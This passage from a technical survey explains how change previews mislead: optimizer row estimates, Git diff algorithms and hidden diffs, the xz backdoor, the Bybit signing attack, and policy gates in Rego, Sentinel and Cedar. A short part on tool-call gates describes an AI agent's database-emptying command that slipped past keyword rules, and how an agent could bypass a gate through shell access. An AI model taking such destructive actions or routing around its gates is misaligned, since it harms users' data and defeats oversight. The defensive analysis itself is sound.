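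To find out how much this matters, the group modified PostgreSQL to accept row counts from outside, then compared query speeds using its own estimates and the true counts. With PostgreSQL's estimates, 38% of the queries ran at about the same speed as with the true counts, and about 11% ran at least ten times slower. Most queries that didn't finish in a reasonable time used a plain nested-loop join, which compares every row of one table with every row of the other. PostgreSQL had chosen this join because it expected very few rows. If the nested loop's estimated cost is 1,000,000 and a hash join's is 1,000,001, PostgreSQL always chooses the nested loop, although this saves almost no time if the estimate is right and can add hours if it is wrong.

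The group switched off plain nested loops and let hash tables grow while the query ran. Fewer than 4% of the queries were then more than twice as slow as with the true counts, even though the estimates were as bad as before. This was for a database with few indexes. With more indexes, the optimizer had more ways to choose a bad plan, and 40% of the queries were slower by a factor of two.

The weights in the cost formula mattered far less than the row estimates. Given the true row counts, PostgreSQL's cost predicted the running time with a median error of 38%, whereas row estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

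### Ten years later

Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025), in *Still Asking*, look back at the benchmark and what followed. They still hold that row estimates are often the main cause of bad plans. They note that the 2015 results on how many join orders an optimizer should search were wrong because of a data-handling mistake. *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass*, a journal version, corrects it.

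The retrospective also acknowledges that an undergraduate coauthor wrote the benchmark's queries by hand, and the group doesn't claim that they represent real workloads. On SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries written by language models, optimizers overestimate as the number of joins grows. An engineer who responded to the 2015 results by multiplying every large join estimate by ten would have made the estimates on SQLStorm worse.

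PostgreSQL 18 still does badly on the original queries. *Bespoke-Card* (Wehrstein, Winter and colleagues, 2026) tested it on all the partial results and found a median q-error of 190.5. *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) used JOB-Light, a simpler set of queries on the same data. PostgreSQL underestimated the size of more than 98% of the partial results with four joins, and the average q-error was over 68,000, though a few extreme cases can dominate an average.

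Researchers have tried to replace the formulas with machine learning. One early model, MSCN, is a neural network that learns from example queries and their true row counts. Iachnyk, Stoian and Kipf (2026), in *Hollywood*, trained it on 90,000 examples and tested it on IMDb and on an artificial film database of their own. (They kept only queries that return at least one row, since the q-error has no value when the true count is zero.) Together with the earlier results, their figures show how much depends on the test:

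| Estimator | Test | Median q-error | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL 9.4 (Leis and colleagues, 2015) | Single-table conditions, IMDb | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| PostgreSQL 16 (Iachnyk and colleagues) | Full benchmark queries, IMDb | 261 | 11,500 |
| MSCN (Iachnyk and colleagues) | Full benchmark queries, IMDb | 4.10 | 194 |
| MSCN (Iachnyk and colleagues) | Full benchmark queries, artificial data | 4.23 | 1,480 |
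| MSCN (Iachnyk and colleagues) | JOB-Light, artificial data | 7.47 | 71,200 |
| PostgreSQL 18 (Wehrstein and colleagues) | All partial results, IMDb | 190.5 | 132,000 |
| Program written by AI agents (Wehrstein and colleagues) | All partial results, IMDb | 11.5 | 1,000 |

MSCN's median error is small in every row. But on JOB-Light with the artificial data, one estimate in twenty is wrong by a factor of 71,200 or more, even though the researchers trained a separate model on that data. Someone who knew only the median would trust the model far too much. On the artificial data, PostgreSQL mostly underestimated, while DuckDB, another open-source database, often overestimated.

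For the last row, Wehrstein and colleagues took a different approach and had two AI agents write a program that estimates row counts for one database. One agent chose the statistics, the other wrote the code, and a separate, fixed program scored each version against the true counts. The process took under an hour and cost less than $10. With the new estimates, PostgreSQL ran all 113 queries in 135 seconds instead of 202. However, the agents tuned the program on the same queries that the researchers used to score it. An estimator for a harder set of queries stores counts for particular search terms in them, such as "Warner". The researchers expect less accurate estimates for queries that differ much from the ones used for tuning, so the figures in the table are probably close to a best case.

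More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better choices. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared PostgreSQL with seven models that predict a plan's running time. All seven predicted more accurately than PostgreSQL on IMDb. But when each model chose the join orders for JOB-Light, none did better than PostgreSQL, whose plans took 510 seconds in total. The worst model's plans took 832 seconds. One likely reason is that the training data mostly came from plans an ordinary optimizer had already picked, so it included few bad plans. If the trainers also dropped queries that ran too long, the data included nested-loop joins mainly where they had worked well.

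Database companies have mostly kept the old formulas. The 2025 retrospective cites the resources needed for training, trouble with changing data and the difficulty of predicting what a learned model will do. It adds that users rarely notice when a query gets faster but quickly report one that gets slower.

### When a different plan runs

PostgreSQL plans a query again before running it, so the plan it uses can differ from the one `EXPLAIN` printed. It has no counterpart to Terraform's saved plan. `ANALYZE` takes a new random sample each time, which can shift the estimates even if the data hasn't changed. In the Northport example, a shift from 1,990 expected customers to 2,010 would be enough to switch the join method. Upgrading PostgreSQL can also change the plan.

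Applications often send a query once with placeholders and then run it many times with different values. PostgreSQL can make a *custom plan* for particular values or a *generic plan* that works for any values. In the manual's example, PostgreSQL estimates 99 rows with the custom plan for ID numbers between 100 and 200, and 500 rows with the generic plan, which doesn't use those numbers. Someone who previews the query with typical values may see a custom plan, while the application runs the generic one.

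Some databases also adapt the plan during the run. If the number of rows that arrive differs from the estimate, they change the order of certain joins or the way they send data between machines. This makes queries faster and more reliable, but the query may not run as the printed plan shows. That is a good tradeoff for a search, since the user cares about the answer and the time it takes, not the steps used to get it.

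### Previewing a bill

BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, has a much more accurate preview because it forecasts something simpler, the amount of data a query will read. Customers pay for that amount under its pay-as-you-go pricing. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes a dry run that checks the query and reports the amount, for example 10,918 bytes, "Assuming the tables are not modified". BigQuery stores each column separately and, for an ordinary table, reads the whole of every column that the query uses. The amount doesn't depend on how many rows match, so BigQuery needs no assumption about independence to forecast it.

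Many users add `LIMIT 1000` to a query to keep it cheap, but on an ordinary table this only shortens the result, and the customer still pays for the full read. The dry run shows this before the query runs, and the figure can surprise people.

*Clustered* tables keep similar rows together, so BigQuery can skip blocks of data that a query doesn't need. It can't determine beforehand how much it will skip, so its estimate is an upper bound. A customer who approves the estimate may pay less but not more, as long as the tables stay the same. The estimate is easy to approve because, unlike most forecasts, it can be wrong in only one direction.

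A customer can also limit the bytes charged for each query. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the query fails without a charge. On a clustered table, this can block a query that would have stayed within the limit. In Google Cloud's sample error message, a query has a limit of 1,000,000 bytes but needs one of at least 10,485,760. That is exactly 10 × 1,024 × 1,024, so it looks like a minimum charge rather than the size of the data. A small query can therefore cost more than its dry run suggests, though the charge for ten megabytes is trivial.

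### Keeping a record of the errors

PostgreSQL prints `rows=100` the same way whether the estimate comes from one condition on one table or from six joins. In the 2015 test, estimates for one condition on one table were nearly always right, but by three joins more than half were off by a factor of ten or more. An approver can't tell which kind of estimate they are looking at unless someone has recorded how earlier estimates turned out.

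A team can build such a record with `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, by saving the estimated and actual row counts of queries it runs anyway. The record should give the 95th percentile as well as the median, separate underestimates from overestimates, and group queries by the number of joins. It must also come from the team's own data, since MSCN's figures changed so much from one database to another. The plan could then show "100 rows, and similar estimates have been up to 120 times too low", which would lead an approver to ask what happens if there are 12,000 rows.

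Feeding the record back into the optimizer is harder than showing it to a person. IBM's Learning Optimizer project, from around 2001, measured the real size of each partial result and used it to correct later estimates. The corrected plan then seemed to need more work than plans the database had never run, because its estimates for those plans were still too low. The optimizer therefore switched to an untested plan that could be worse. Leis and colleagues call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance" in their 2025 retrospective and suspect that many learned optimizers have the same problem.

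For a command that changes data, the number of rows can also be checked during the run. Suppose someone counts the inactive customers, finds 41,200, and approves the deletion on that basis. The program can run the deletion in a transaction, read the number of deleted rows that PostgreSQL reports, and roll back if it is far from 41,200. Matching numbers don't prove that the right customers were deleted, but the check would keep a deletion of 900,000 rows from taking effect.

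## Code diffs: how they are computed and when they misrepresent a change

A code diff compares two texts that already exist, so applying the listed additions and deletions to the old text always produces the new one. A diff can still mislead a reviewer because the review page may leave out part of the change, or because the text under review may not be the program that people run.

### One change, two diffs

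Git, the version-control program that most developers use, stores a snapshot of all the files, not the edits, each time a programmer saves a *commit*. When someone asks for a diff, Git takes two snapshots and looks for a short list of deleted and inserted lines that turns one into the other. Many such lists exist for the same pair of snapshots (Glodny, 2025, *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*), so no diff is the only correct one.

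Suppose a six-line script makes a backup and then deletes the five oldest log files, one per line (the commands are invented). A programmer moves the backup to the end. By default, Git uses an algorithm named after Eugene Myers, which would display the change like this:

```
-backup
 delete-oldest-log
 delete-oldest-log
 delete-oldest-log
 delete-oldest-log
 delete-oldest-log
+backup
```

Git's *histogram* algorithm would display the same change like this:

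```
+delete-oldest-log
+delete-oldest-log
+delete-oldest-log
+delete-oldest-log
+delete-oldest-log
 backup
-delete-oldest-log
-delete-oldest-log
-delete-oldest-log
-delete-oldest-log
-delete-oldest-log
```

If the old version has *N* lines, the new one has *M*, and the diff keeps *L* lines unchanged, the number of changed lines is *N* + *M* − 2*L*. The upper diff keeps five lines, so it has 6 + 6 − 10 = 2 changes. The lower one keeps only the backup line, so it has 6 + 6 − 2 = 10.

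Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, treats computing a diff as finding the shortest path across a grid. A step to the right deletes a line of the old text, and a step down inserts a line of the new one. Where the next lines match, a diagonal step keeps the line and doesn't add to the path's length. The algorithm finds how far it can get with no changes, then with one, then with two, and stops when it reaches the far corner. In the script, the first lines differ, so the path must start with a change. Deleting `backup` lets it keep all five deletion commands, and a second change, inserting `backup` at the end, completes the path.

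To split the file, the histogram algorithm counts how often each line occurs in the old version, then searches the new version for matching stretches, preferring longer ones and ones that contain a rarer line. It finds the five deletion commands first, but chooses `backup` instead because that line occurs only once. It then compares the parts above and below `backup` separately and finds no more matches.

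The longer diff is clumsy here, although it clearly shows that the script now deletes the logs before backing anything up. In ordinary code, preferring rare lines usually helps, because the most common lines are blank or contain a single bracket, and matching those can mix unrelated pieces of code together. *Git* (2024), a blog post adapted from the book *Boost Your Git DX*, compares the two algorithms on a function that gains a new check at the top. Myers' algorithm spreads the check among the old lines and shows an unchanged line as deleted and re-added, while the histogram algorithm shows the check as one new block. Both diffs add ten lines and remove six, so the difference isn't due to length.

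To find out how often the choice matters, Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, ran both algorithms on the history of 14 Java projects. Depending on the project, the number of added or deleted lines differed in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits, and the position of the changed lines in 2.8% to 13.9%. Two of the researchers then judged a random sample of 377 files for which the displays differed:

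| Judged better | Program code (243 files) | Comments and other text (134 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Myers | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Neither | 20.6% | 71.6% |

These are two people's opinions, and they cover only files where the algorithms disagreed. For most changes, a reviewer would see the same diff with either algorithm.

The choice of diff algorithm matters more for programs that use the changed lines as data. One common way to find the commit that introduced a bug is to trace the lines that the fix deleted. In ten other projects, the two algorithms gave different lines for 6.0% to 13.3% of bug fixes. A rule requiring a second reviewer for changes of more than five lines would have the same problem, since our script would need one under only one of the algorithms.

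Git's manual page *diff-algorithm-option* still lists Myers' algorithm as the default, but according to Glodny, Git uses the histogram algorithm by default for merges. The lines a reviewer sees as changed may therefore differ from the ones Git uses when merging.

### The wrong base version

Programmers usually prepare a change on a *branch*, a separate line of commits, and then open a *pull request*, which asks the team to review the branch and merge it into the main code. The diff depends on which version of the main code the tool compares with the branch.

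Suppose the branch splits off on Monday, and a colleague fixes a security hole in the main version on Tuesday. If a reviewer then compares the latest main version with the branch, the diff shows the fix as a deletion because the branch doesn't contain it, although merging the branch would leave the fix in place. GitHub avoids this error by comparing the branch with the last commit it shares with the main version, which is Monday's. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* explains that the diff then shows only what the branch introduces.

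However, the team will merge the branch into Wednesday's version. If the colleague has renamed the function `send` to `send_mail`, and the branch adds a new call to `send`, each diff looks fine on its own. Git may merge them without reporting a conflict, because they change different lines. The merged program then fails when it reaches the new call. GitHub's *Branches* states that the page shows what would change if the pull request merged. That fairly describes the edited lines, but it doesn't mean anyone has looked at the combined program.

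Glodny found that when two branches add different lines at the same position, Git sometimes keeps both, one after the other, instead of reporting a conflict. GitHub advises programmers to merge the main branch into their own often, so that the reviewer sees the change against recent code. Running the tests on the merged version would also catch the renamed function.

### What the review page leaves out

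Code hosts limit the size of the diffs they display. GitHub's *Repository limits* and a copy of GitLab's *Diff limits administration* give these figures:

| Limit for one diff | GitHub | GitLab (default) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Files | 300 | 1,000 |
| Size | 1 MB | 200 KB |

When a diff is too large, GitHub may show only the part within its limit. It also loads only 400 lines of a single file automatically. GitLab collapses files once a diff reaches a tenth of any limit. Above the limit, it labels them "Too large" and doesn't let reviewers expand them on the page. An approval still covers the whole change, including files the reviewer never opened.

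Teams can also hide files on purpose by marking them as generated (written by a program) in a settings file in the repository, which makes GitHub collapse them in diffs. This is sensible when the generator is reliable and someone reviews its input. But nothing forces a marked file to match the generator's output, so it is safer to have an automatic check regenerate the file and compare the two. Changes to the settings file also deserve careful review, since they determine what future reviewers see.

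*Lock files* are a common reason to hide parts of a diff. They record the exact version of every outside package a program uses, and often a fingerprint of its contents, so updating one package can rewrite thousands of lines. KotlinIsland, in *Minimize diffs of files matching `linguist-generated` in .gitattributes*, asked GitLab to collapse such files because "I don't want to look at massive lock files etc all the time". More reviewers will probably want this as AI tools give them more code to read. But a lock file change can bring in more new code than the rest of the pull request, and even the expanded diff shows only version numbers and fingerprints. GitHub offers a separate view that lists the changed packages and any known security holes. To see the new code, the reviewer would have to compare the two versions of the package.

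Reviewers can also choose to ignore changes in spacing. This makes a diff much shorter after someone has re-indented a file, and in languages that mark blocks with brackets it rarely hides anything important. In Python, though, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition. Here is an invented example, before and after an edit:

```
if request.confirmed:
    write_log(account)
    delete(account)
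```

```
if request.confirmed:
    write_log(account)
delete(account)
```

The old code deletes an account only after confirmation, and the new code deletes it every time. With spacing ignored, the diff is empty.

A line-by-line comparison doesn't work for *binary files*, such as images and compressed archives, because they don't consist of lines of text. Git normally reports only that two binary files differ. GitHub can display some formats, including images, for up to 25 files in a diff. For anything else, the reviewer must open the file in a suitable program or trust the author.

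Moved code has the opposite problem, because the diff shows too much. Wizard Zines' *the diff algorithm* explains that Git treats moving a file as deleting it and adding a new one. Git infers that a file has moved when the old and new contents are similar enough. It doesn't do this for a function that moves from one file to another, so a reviewer may see 300 deleted lines in one place and 300 new ones in another, and a change to one of those lines is very hard to spot. Git can colour moved lines differently, which helps. Authors can also move the code in one commit and edit it in the next.

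The diff may also be complete and very short, yet say little about the consequences:

```
-MAX_WAIT_SECONDS = 30
+MAX_WAIT_SECONDS = 3
```

Suppose forty other parts of the program use this number, including one that waits for a bank to confirm payments, which usually takes five seconds. Payments would start to fail, but the diff wouldn't show the code that handles them because that code hasn't changed. GitHub's link to the whole file doesn't help if the payment code is in another file. The reviewer would have to search for every use of the name, or run tests that include a slow bank. This is the same kind of gap as the stopped server in the t2.large plan, except that here a careful reviewer could find the missing information in the repository.

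### Characters that display misleadingly

In 2021, researchers showed that some text characters display differently from how a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, reads them. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for representing text on computers, has since recommended that editors and review tools lay out each element of the code separately, so that the order on the screen matches the order the compiler reads. It also recommends that compilers and other checking tools warn about names that look alike but consist of different characters.

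GitHub puts a warning above any file that contains bidirectional control characters and lets the reader reveal them, and GitLab highlights them in diffs. Neither host bans them, because people who write in Arabic or Hebrew need some of them for ordinary text. A team that has no use for them can reject them automatically, which is more reliable than relying on reviewers to notice a warning.

### From reviewed source to shipped program

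Most people install a package built from the source code that reviewers read, and the build can introduce changes that don't appear in any code diff.

In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in nearly every version of Linux. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that let an attacker take control of some machines over the internet. The contributor who added it had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer and had become a maintainer too.

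Part of the malicious code was in the public repository, inside binary files that looked like test data. The step that activated it was only in the project's release archives. Someone who read every diff in the repository would have seen opaque test files and no code that used them maliciously. Release archives for such projects normally contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so the extra material didn't stand out. Freund found the backdoor before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux releases, but only because he investigated a small delay.

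One remedy is a *reproducible build*, in which several parties independently build the same source with the same tools and instructions, then check that the results are bit-for-bit identical. If one result differs, somebody's build has added or changed something. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as the package including the build time or a folder name, so developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch means much.

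The other remedy is *signed provenance*, a record of how a package was built. The build service lists the commit it used, the instructions it followed and a fingerprint of the finished file, then signs the record cryptographically. Before installing the package, a program can verify the signature, check that the fingerprint matches the file, and refuse anything that didn't come from the expected repository.

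In the xz case, the value of either remedy depends heavily on the starting point. Two parties building from the same published archive could have produced matching copies of the compromised program. To catch the compromise, they would have had to build from the repository, or compare the archive with it and account for every extra file. The contributor signed the archives personally, which proved who had released them but not what they contained. Provenance from an independent build service would have been more useful because it would have tied each archive to a commit that others could inspect.

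Neither remedy determines whether the source is safe. A malicious change that reviewers accept into the repository will still build reproducibly and carry a valid signature. The remedies make code review more useful because the program that people install then corresponds to the code that the reviewers read.

### The Bybit theft

Sometimes the display itself is false. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction, and they approved this one.

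The signers used a web page run by Safe, the wallet's supplier. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. The page showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, while their signing devices received a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless signer, but it did little here because all the signers relied on the same page.

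Nothing was wrong with the cryptography, and the signatures were valid for the transaction that the devices received. The fault was that the page's description and the transaction had no necessary connection. To prevent this, a tool has to derive the display from the exact bytes to be executed:

1. The approval tool receives the final bytes of the command or transaction.
2. It decodes them into a description, without using any description supplied by the program that asks for approval.
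3. The person approves, and the tool signs a fingerprint of those same bytes.
4. The system that executes the change runs only bytes that match the signed fingerprint.

A saved Terraform plan comes fairly close to this standard, and Linux's `try` meets it for files. PowerShell's `-WhatIf` doesn't, because nothing ties its message to the code that makes the change. Code review meets part of the standard. Git identifies each commit by a fingerprint of its contents, so an approval can refer to one exact version, provided the host doesn't carry the approval over to later commits. But the page that displays the diff can hide files or whitespace changes.

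The decoding has to produce something a person can understand. The signers' devices held the real transaction, but an owner who sees only a long string of digits is unlikely to notice a problem. The decoding program also needs to be protected from anyone who might tamper with the request, so it is better to run it on the signer's own device than on the requesting web page. If the device can't decode a transaction, it should refuse to sign by default, even though this will sometimes block a legitimate transfer.

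## Automated policy rules on proposed changes

A program can easily parse data that people find unreadable, like the Bybit transaction, so many teams have a policy gate check proposed changes before or instead of a person. They usually keep the gate's rules in text files and review them like other code, a practice called *policy as code*.

### One rule and one plan

A gate reads a description of the change in a fixed format, checks it against its rules, and returns a verdict or a list of violations. For Terraform, the description is the saved plan converted to JSON, a text format that programs can parse. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the plan gives each resource's address (its name in the configuration), type, list of actions, and old, new and unknown values.

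The rule below forbids deleting a database unless its address is on a list of exceptions. It is written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that tests structured data against rules.

```
package terraform.databases

exceptions := {"aws_db_instance.old_reports"}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in rc.change.actions
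    not rc.address in exceptions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [rc.address])
}
```

Open Policy Agent goes through the plan's changes and adds a message to the list `deny` whenever all the conditions hold. An invented plan with four changes would give these results:

| Address | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| aws_db_instance.old_reports | delete | Passes, as a named exception |
| aws_db_instance.customers | delete, create | Violation |
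| aws_db_instance.orders | update | Passes |
| aws_instance.web | delete | Passes, because it is a server |

The output is one message, "aws_db_instance.customers would be deleted". In the hosted version of Terraform, HashiCorp treats an empty list as a pass.

The customers database is a forced replacement, which the plan records as a list of two actions, a deletion followed by a creation. HashiCorp lists them separately so that a rule can catch every deletion by searching the list for "delete". However, *Import*, HashiCorp's guide to plan data in its policy language, Sentinel, recommends comparing the whole list. A rule that looked for exactly `["delete"]` would let Terraform destroy the customers database and build an empty one.

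InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026) reported the public beta of Terraform policy, HashiCorp's newer policy language. According to HashiCorp's *Policy Configuration Reference*, its resource rules run only when Terraform creates or updates a resource, unless the rule's author lists other operations. A rule against deletions would therefore never run on a deletion if its author left out that setting.

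Exceptions are listed by address, which is just a name in a file, so an exception for a deleted database called `old_reports` would also apply to a new database with that name. The team should remove an exception once the deletion is done, and the author of a change shouldn't be able to add one alone.

### Where the gate stands

A gate on the plan file runs after Terraform computes the plan and before anyone applies it. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three settings for what happens when a Sentinel rule fails:

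| Level | Effect of a violation |
|---|---|
| Advisory (the default) | The user gets a warning, or Sentinel logs one |
| Soft mandatory | The change stops unless someone overrides the rule |
| Hard mandatory | The change stops, and the only way around it is to remove the rule |

The team sets the enforcement level separately from the rule, so the same rule can be advisory for test systems and hard mandatory for production. Overriding a failed rule also leaves a record of who chose to ignore it. Anyone who can edit the rules can weaken or remove a hard mandatory one, so its protection depends on controlling who has that access.

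A plan gate doesn't cover changes made outside Terraform, such as an engineer deleting the database in the AWS console. The plan it checks can also be incomplete, because Terraform lets a user limit a run to selected resources, and Sentinel's list of changes then includes only those. HashiCorp warns that this can cause problems for rules that rely on a particular resource being listed, and suggests forbidding such runs if that is a concern.

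A gate at the server covers every route, because each request has to pass through the server. In Kubernetes, an administrator can write a *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, a rule that the API server evaluates itself instead of calling a webhook. The sample rule in Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* requires every Deployment to run at least two copies:

```
object.spec.replicas >= 2
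```

The rule does nothing until the administrator adds a *binding*, a second object that sets where the rule applies and whether a violation leads to a refusal, a warning or an entry in the audit log. If the binding selects namespaces by an ordinary label, anyone with full access to a namespace can remove the label and escape the rule. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* shows that the error message for a refused request names the rule and the failed condition. A dry run triggers the same refusal. Objects that already break the rule stay as they are.

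A gate on an AI agent's *tool call* has less information to check. A tool call is the language model's request to run a program with specific arguments, and the software around the model can check the request before running anything. The gate receives the tool's name and arguments but usually no predicted result, so its rules have to be based on the wording of the request. A rule that blocks commands containing "reset" or "drop" would have allowed the `prisma migrate diff` command that emptied the developer's database.

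Rules work better on narrow tools. Suppose an agent has a tool that only deletes databases and takes the database's name as its argument. Cedar, a language for access rules developed at Amazon, suits this case because each rule specifies who may do what to which object, and under what conditions:

```
forbid (
  principal in Group::"agents",
  action == Action::"DeleteDatabase",
  resource
)
unless { resource.deletion_approved };
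```

This rule is meant to stop agents from deleting any database that nobody has approved for deletion. But *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a database has no `deletion_approved` field, looking it up causes an error, and Cedar ignores the prohibition. The agent could then delete the database if another rule permits deletions. Cedar's validator should catch this beforehand if the team runs it and has declared the field as optional.

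According to the documentation of OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, administrators use the `failurePolicy` setting to choose whether an error in a rule counts as a violation or has no effect. For a rule that protects data, an error should normally block the change.

A gate on tool calls covers only the tools it checks. If the agent can run shell commands and read the database password from a file, it can connect to the database through another program. The database's own access rights apply whichever program the agent uses, so they should stay in place alongside the gate.

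### A rule meets an unknown value

Suppose a company forbids servers with a public internet address. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial, includes a sample plan for a server whose owner chose only the disk image and the machine type. The plan marks 28 of the server's settings as unknown. One of them, `associate_public_ip_address`, determines whether the server gets a public address. Two rules that look equivalent give different answers:

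| Rule | Setting is true | Setting is false | Setting is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if the setting is true | Reject | Pass | Pass |
| Reject unless the setting is false | Reject | Pass | Reject |

An author can easily make a rule pass or reject a plan with an unknown value without noticing the choice. Passing the plan may put a server on the internet. Rejecting it is safer, but a team that rejected every plan with an unknown value could never create a server, because a server's identifier is unknown until the server exists.

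Rejection works well for this setting because the owner can write "false" in the configuration and plan again. The same is true of any value the user can choose. Rejection doesn't help with values that AWS assigns or that depend on another resource in the same plan.

Rules can also miss that a value is unknown. The `planned_values` section of the JSON plan leaves unknown values out or sets them to null, so they look like settings nobody filled in. A separate map, `after_unknown`, identifies the unknown values, and HashiCorp's guide to Sentinel has a sample rule that uses it to reject servers whose disk image is unknown.

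Even that map can lack detail. In *JSON plan output data missing?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user shows a printed plan with nine unknown fields for a server's disk, including whether it is encrypted. The JSON replaces all nine with a single entry, `"ebs_block_device": true`. A rule that looked up the encryption field by name would not find it in either place.

A setting that mixes known and unknown values is worse, because one unknown item makes Terraform mark the whole setting as unknown, as Roger Berlind explains in *Sentinel checks of mixed values (references and constants)*. Sentinel could therefore miss that a firewall rule admits the entire internet if the rule also includes an address range not yet determined. A policy rule can look in the plan's configuration section, which gives constant values and lists references to other resources, but HashiCorp notes that this section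 leaves out some generated blocks.

Only a check on the real value is conclusive. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* states that Sentinel and Open Policy Agent run only at the planning stage in its hosted service. The Terraform policy framework checks plug-ins and modules before Terraform downloads them, known values after the plan, and the remaining values after the apply step.

By then, though, it is too late to refuse the change. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* explains that the service notifies the team, and that someone has to fix the violation by hand and deploy again. A public server would stay public until that second deployment.

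Terraform's second plan would often be a better place for the policy check, because it includes the values that come from other resources. Users can attach *preconditions* to a resource to stop a change at this stage, but these don't restrain the person who writes the configuration, because that person also writes the preconditions. Only the cloud service can reject a change based on values that the service itself assigns.

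### Proving a property of every request

A rule about access rights can go wrong even when every value is known, because rights depend on how several statements combine. Amazon's Zelkova checks the effect of a set of access rules, called a *policy*, on every possible request. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) uses a university course as an example to describe how Zelkova works.

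Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova translates each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. With *p* for the person and *r* for the file, and leaving out the action, which is always reading, the formulas are:

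```
X = (p = students and r = Exam)
    or (p = assistants and (r = Exam or r = Answers))

Y = (r is in the course folder)
    and not (p = students and r = Answers)
```

To find out whether Y allows everything X allows, Zelkova searches for a request that makes X true and Y false. It uses an *SMT solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Here no such request exists, because Y lets students read the exam and assistants read both files.

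The opposite search succeeds. Y lets students read any other file in the folder, such as the class roster, and lets a stranger read the answers, because the exception covers only students. A simple scan for suspicious patterns might flag the wildcard in Y, but Backes and colleagues point out that such scans don't fully account for how statements interact. Testing every possible request would take too long.

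This comparison makes a good preview of a change to access rights. If the old policy already allowed every request that the new one allows, the change gives nobody new access, and a gate could approve it on that point without asking anyone. Otherwise the solver finds an example of new access, such as "a stranger can read the answers", which is much easier to judge than a text diff of the policy.

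Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, but wildcards can make some questions extremely hard. Cedar's designers left out features that would make the analysis difficult. *Cedar* (2024) reports a translation into logic that is decidable, sound and complete for policies that pass the type checks. This means that a solver can in principle always settle the question, never proves a false property, and never reports a violation that couldn't happen. A team that tidies up its Cedar rules can therefore prove that the new set allows exactly the same requests as the old one.

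Such proofs cover less than they may seem to. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues show in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (2025) that proofs about separate policies can't simply be combined. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a file from a storage bucket in account 222:

| Bucket's policy admits account 111 | Ace's own policy allows the read | Result |
|---|---|---|
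| Yes | No | Denied |
| No | Yes | Denied |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed |

In the last row, AWS allows the read although the bucket's policy names only the account, because the account passes its access on to Ace. The bucket's policy therefore doesn't have to allow Ace's request itself, and Zelkova returns "no" for Ace even in this row when it analyses that policy alone. Barnett and colleagues built a model that includes this delegation and compared its results with those of the real authorization system and with the documentation. The comparison exposed unusual cases that led AWS to revise its documentation. A proof still applies only to the model, and testing can only make it likely that the real system behaves the same way.

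The property also has to mean what people think it means. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS had to define "not public" mathematically. Roughly, a policy is public if it grants access to anyone outside a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users. A check that counts each internet address as a separate party may label a policy public when it admits only a company's own large network.

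Few customers can write such properties. Amazon's Access Analyzer therefore lists who has access so that the customer can judge whether it is intended, as *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes. The customer can still judge wrongly, and a proof that only one agent can delete databases doesn't show that the agent will delete the right one.

### False alarms and missed cases

Teams often start with an *infrastructure-code scanner*, a program that checks configuration files against a large set of ready-made rules. Two numbers describe its accuracy. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real problems it flags.

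Suppose a company has 1,000 storage buckets, 20 of which are public by mistake. A scanner flags 90 buckets, including 18 of those 20, so its recall is 18/20 = 90% and its precision is 18/90 = 20%. But suppose the other 72 are also public, on purpose, because they hold images for a website. If the scanner is judged only on whether it recognises public buckets, all 90 alarms are correct and its precision is 100%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know who judged the alarms and by what standard. The lower figure matters for a gate, because each of the 72 alarms would stop legitimate work.

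A team can measure a new rule's false alarm rate by running the rule at the advisory level for a few weeks, or on last year's saved plans, and asking the owners of the flagged resources which alarms were right. Missed problems are harder to count because they produce no alarm.

The rules in Open Policy Agent's tutorial show how easily a problem can slip through. They score each plan by adding 10 points for creating a group of servers, 100 for deleting one, 1 for creating a single server and 10 for deleting one. A plan is approved automatically if it scores below 30 and doesn't touch IAM, the AWS service that controls access rights. The first sample plan scores 11 and passes. A larger one, which creates three groups and a server, scores 31 and fails.

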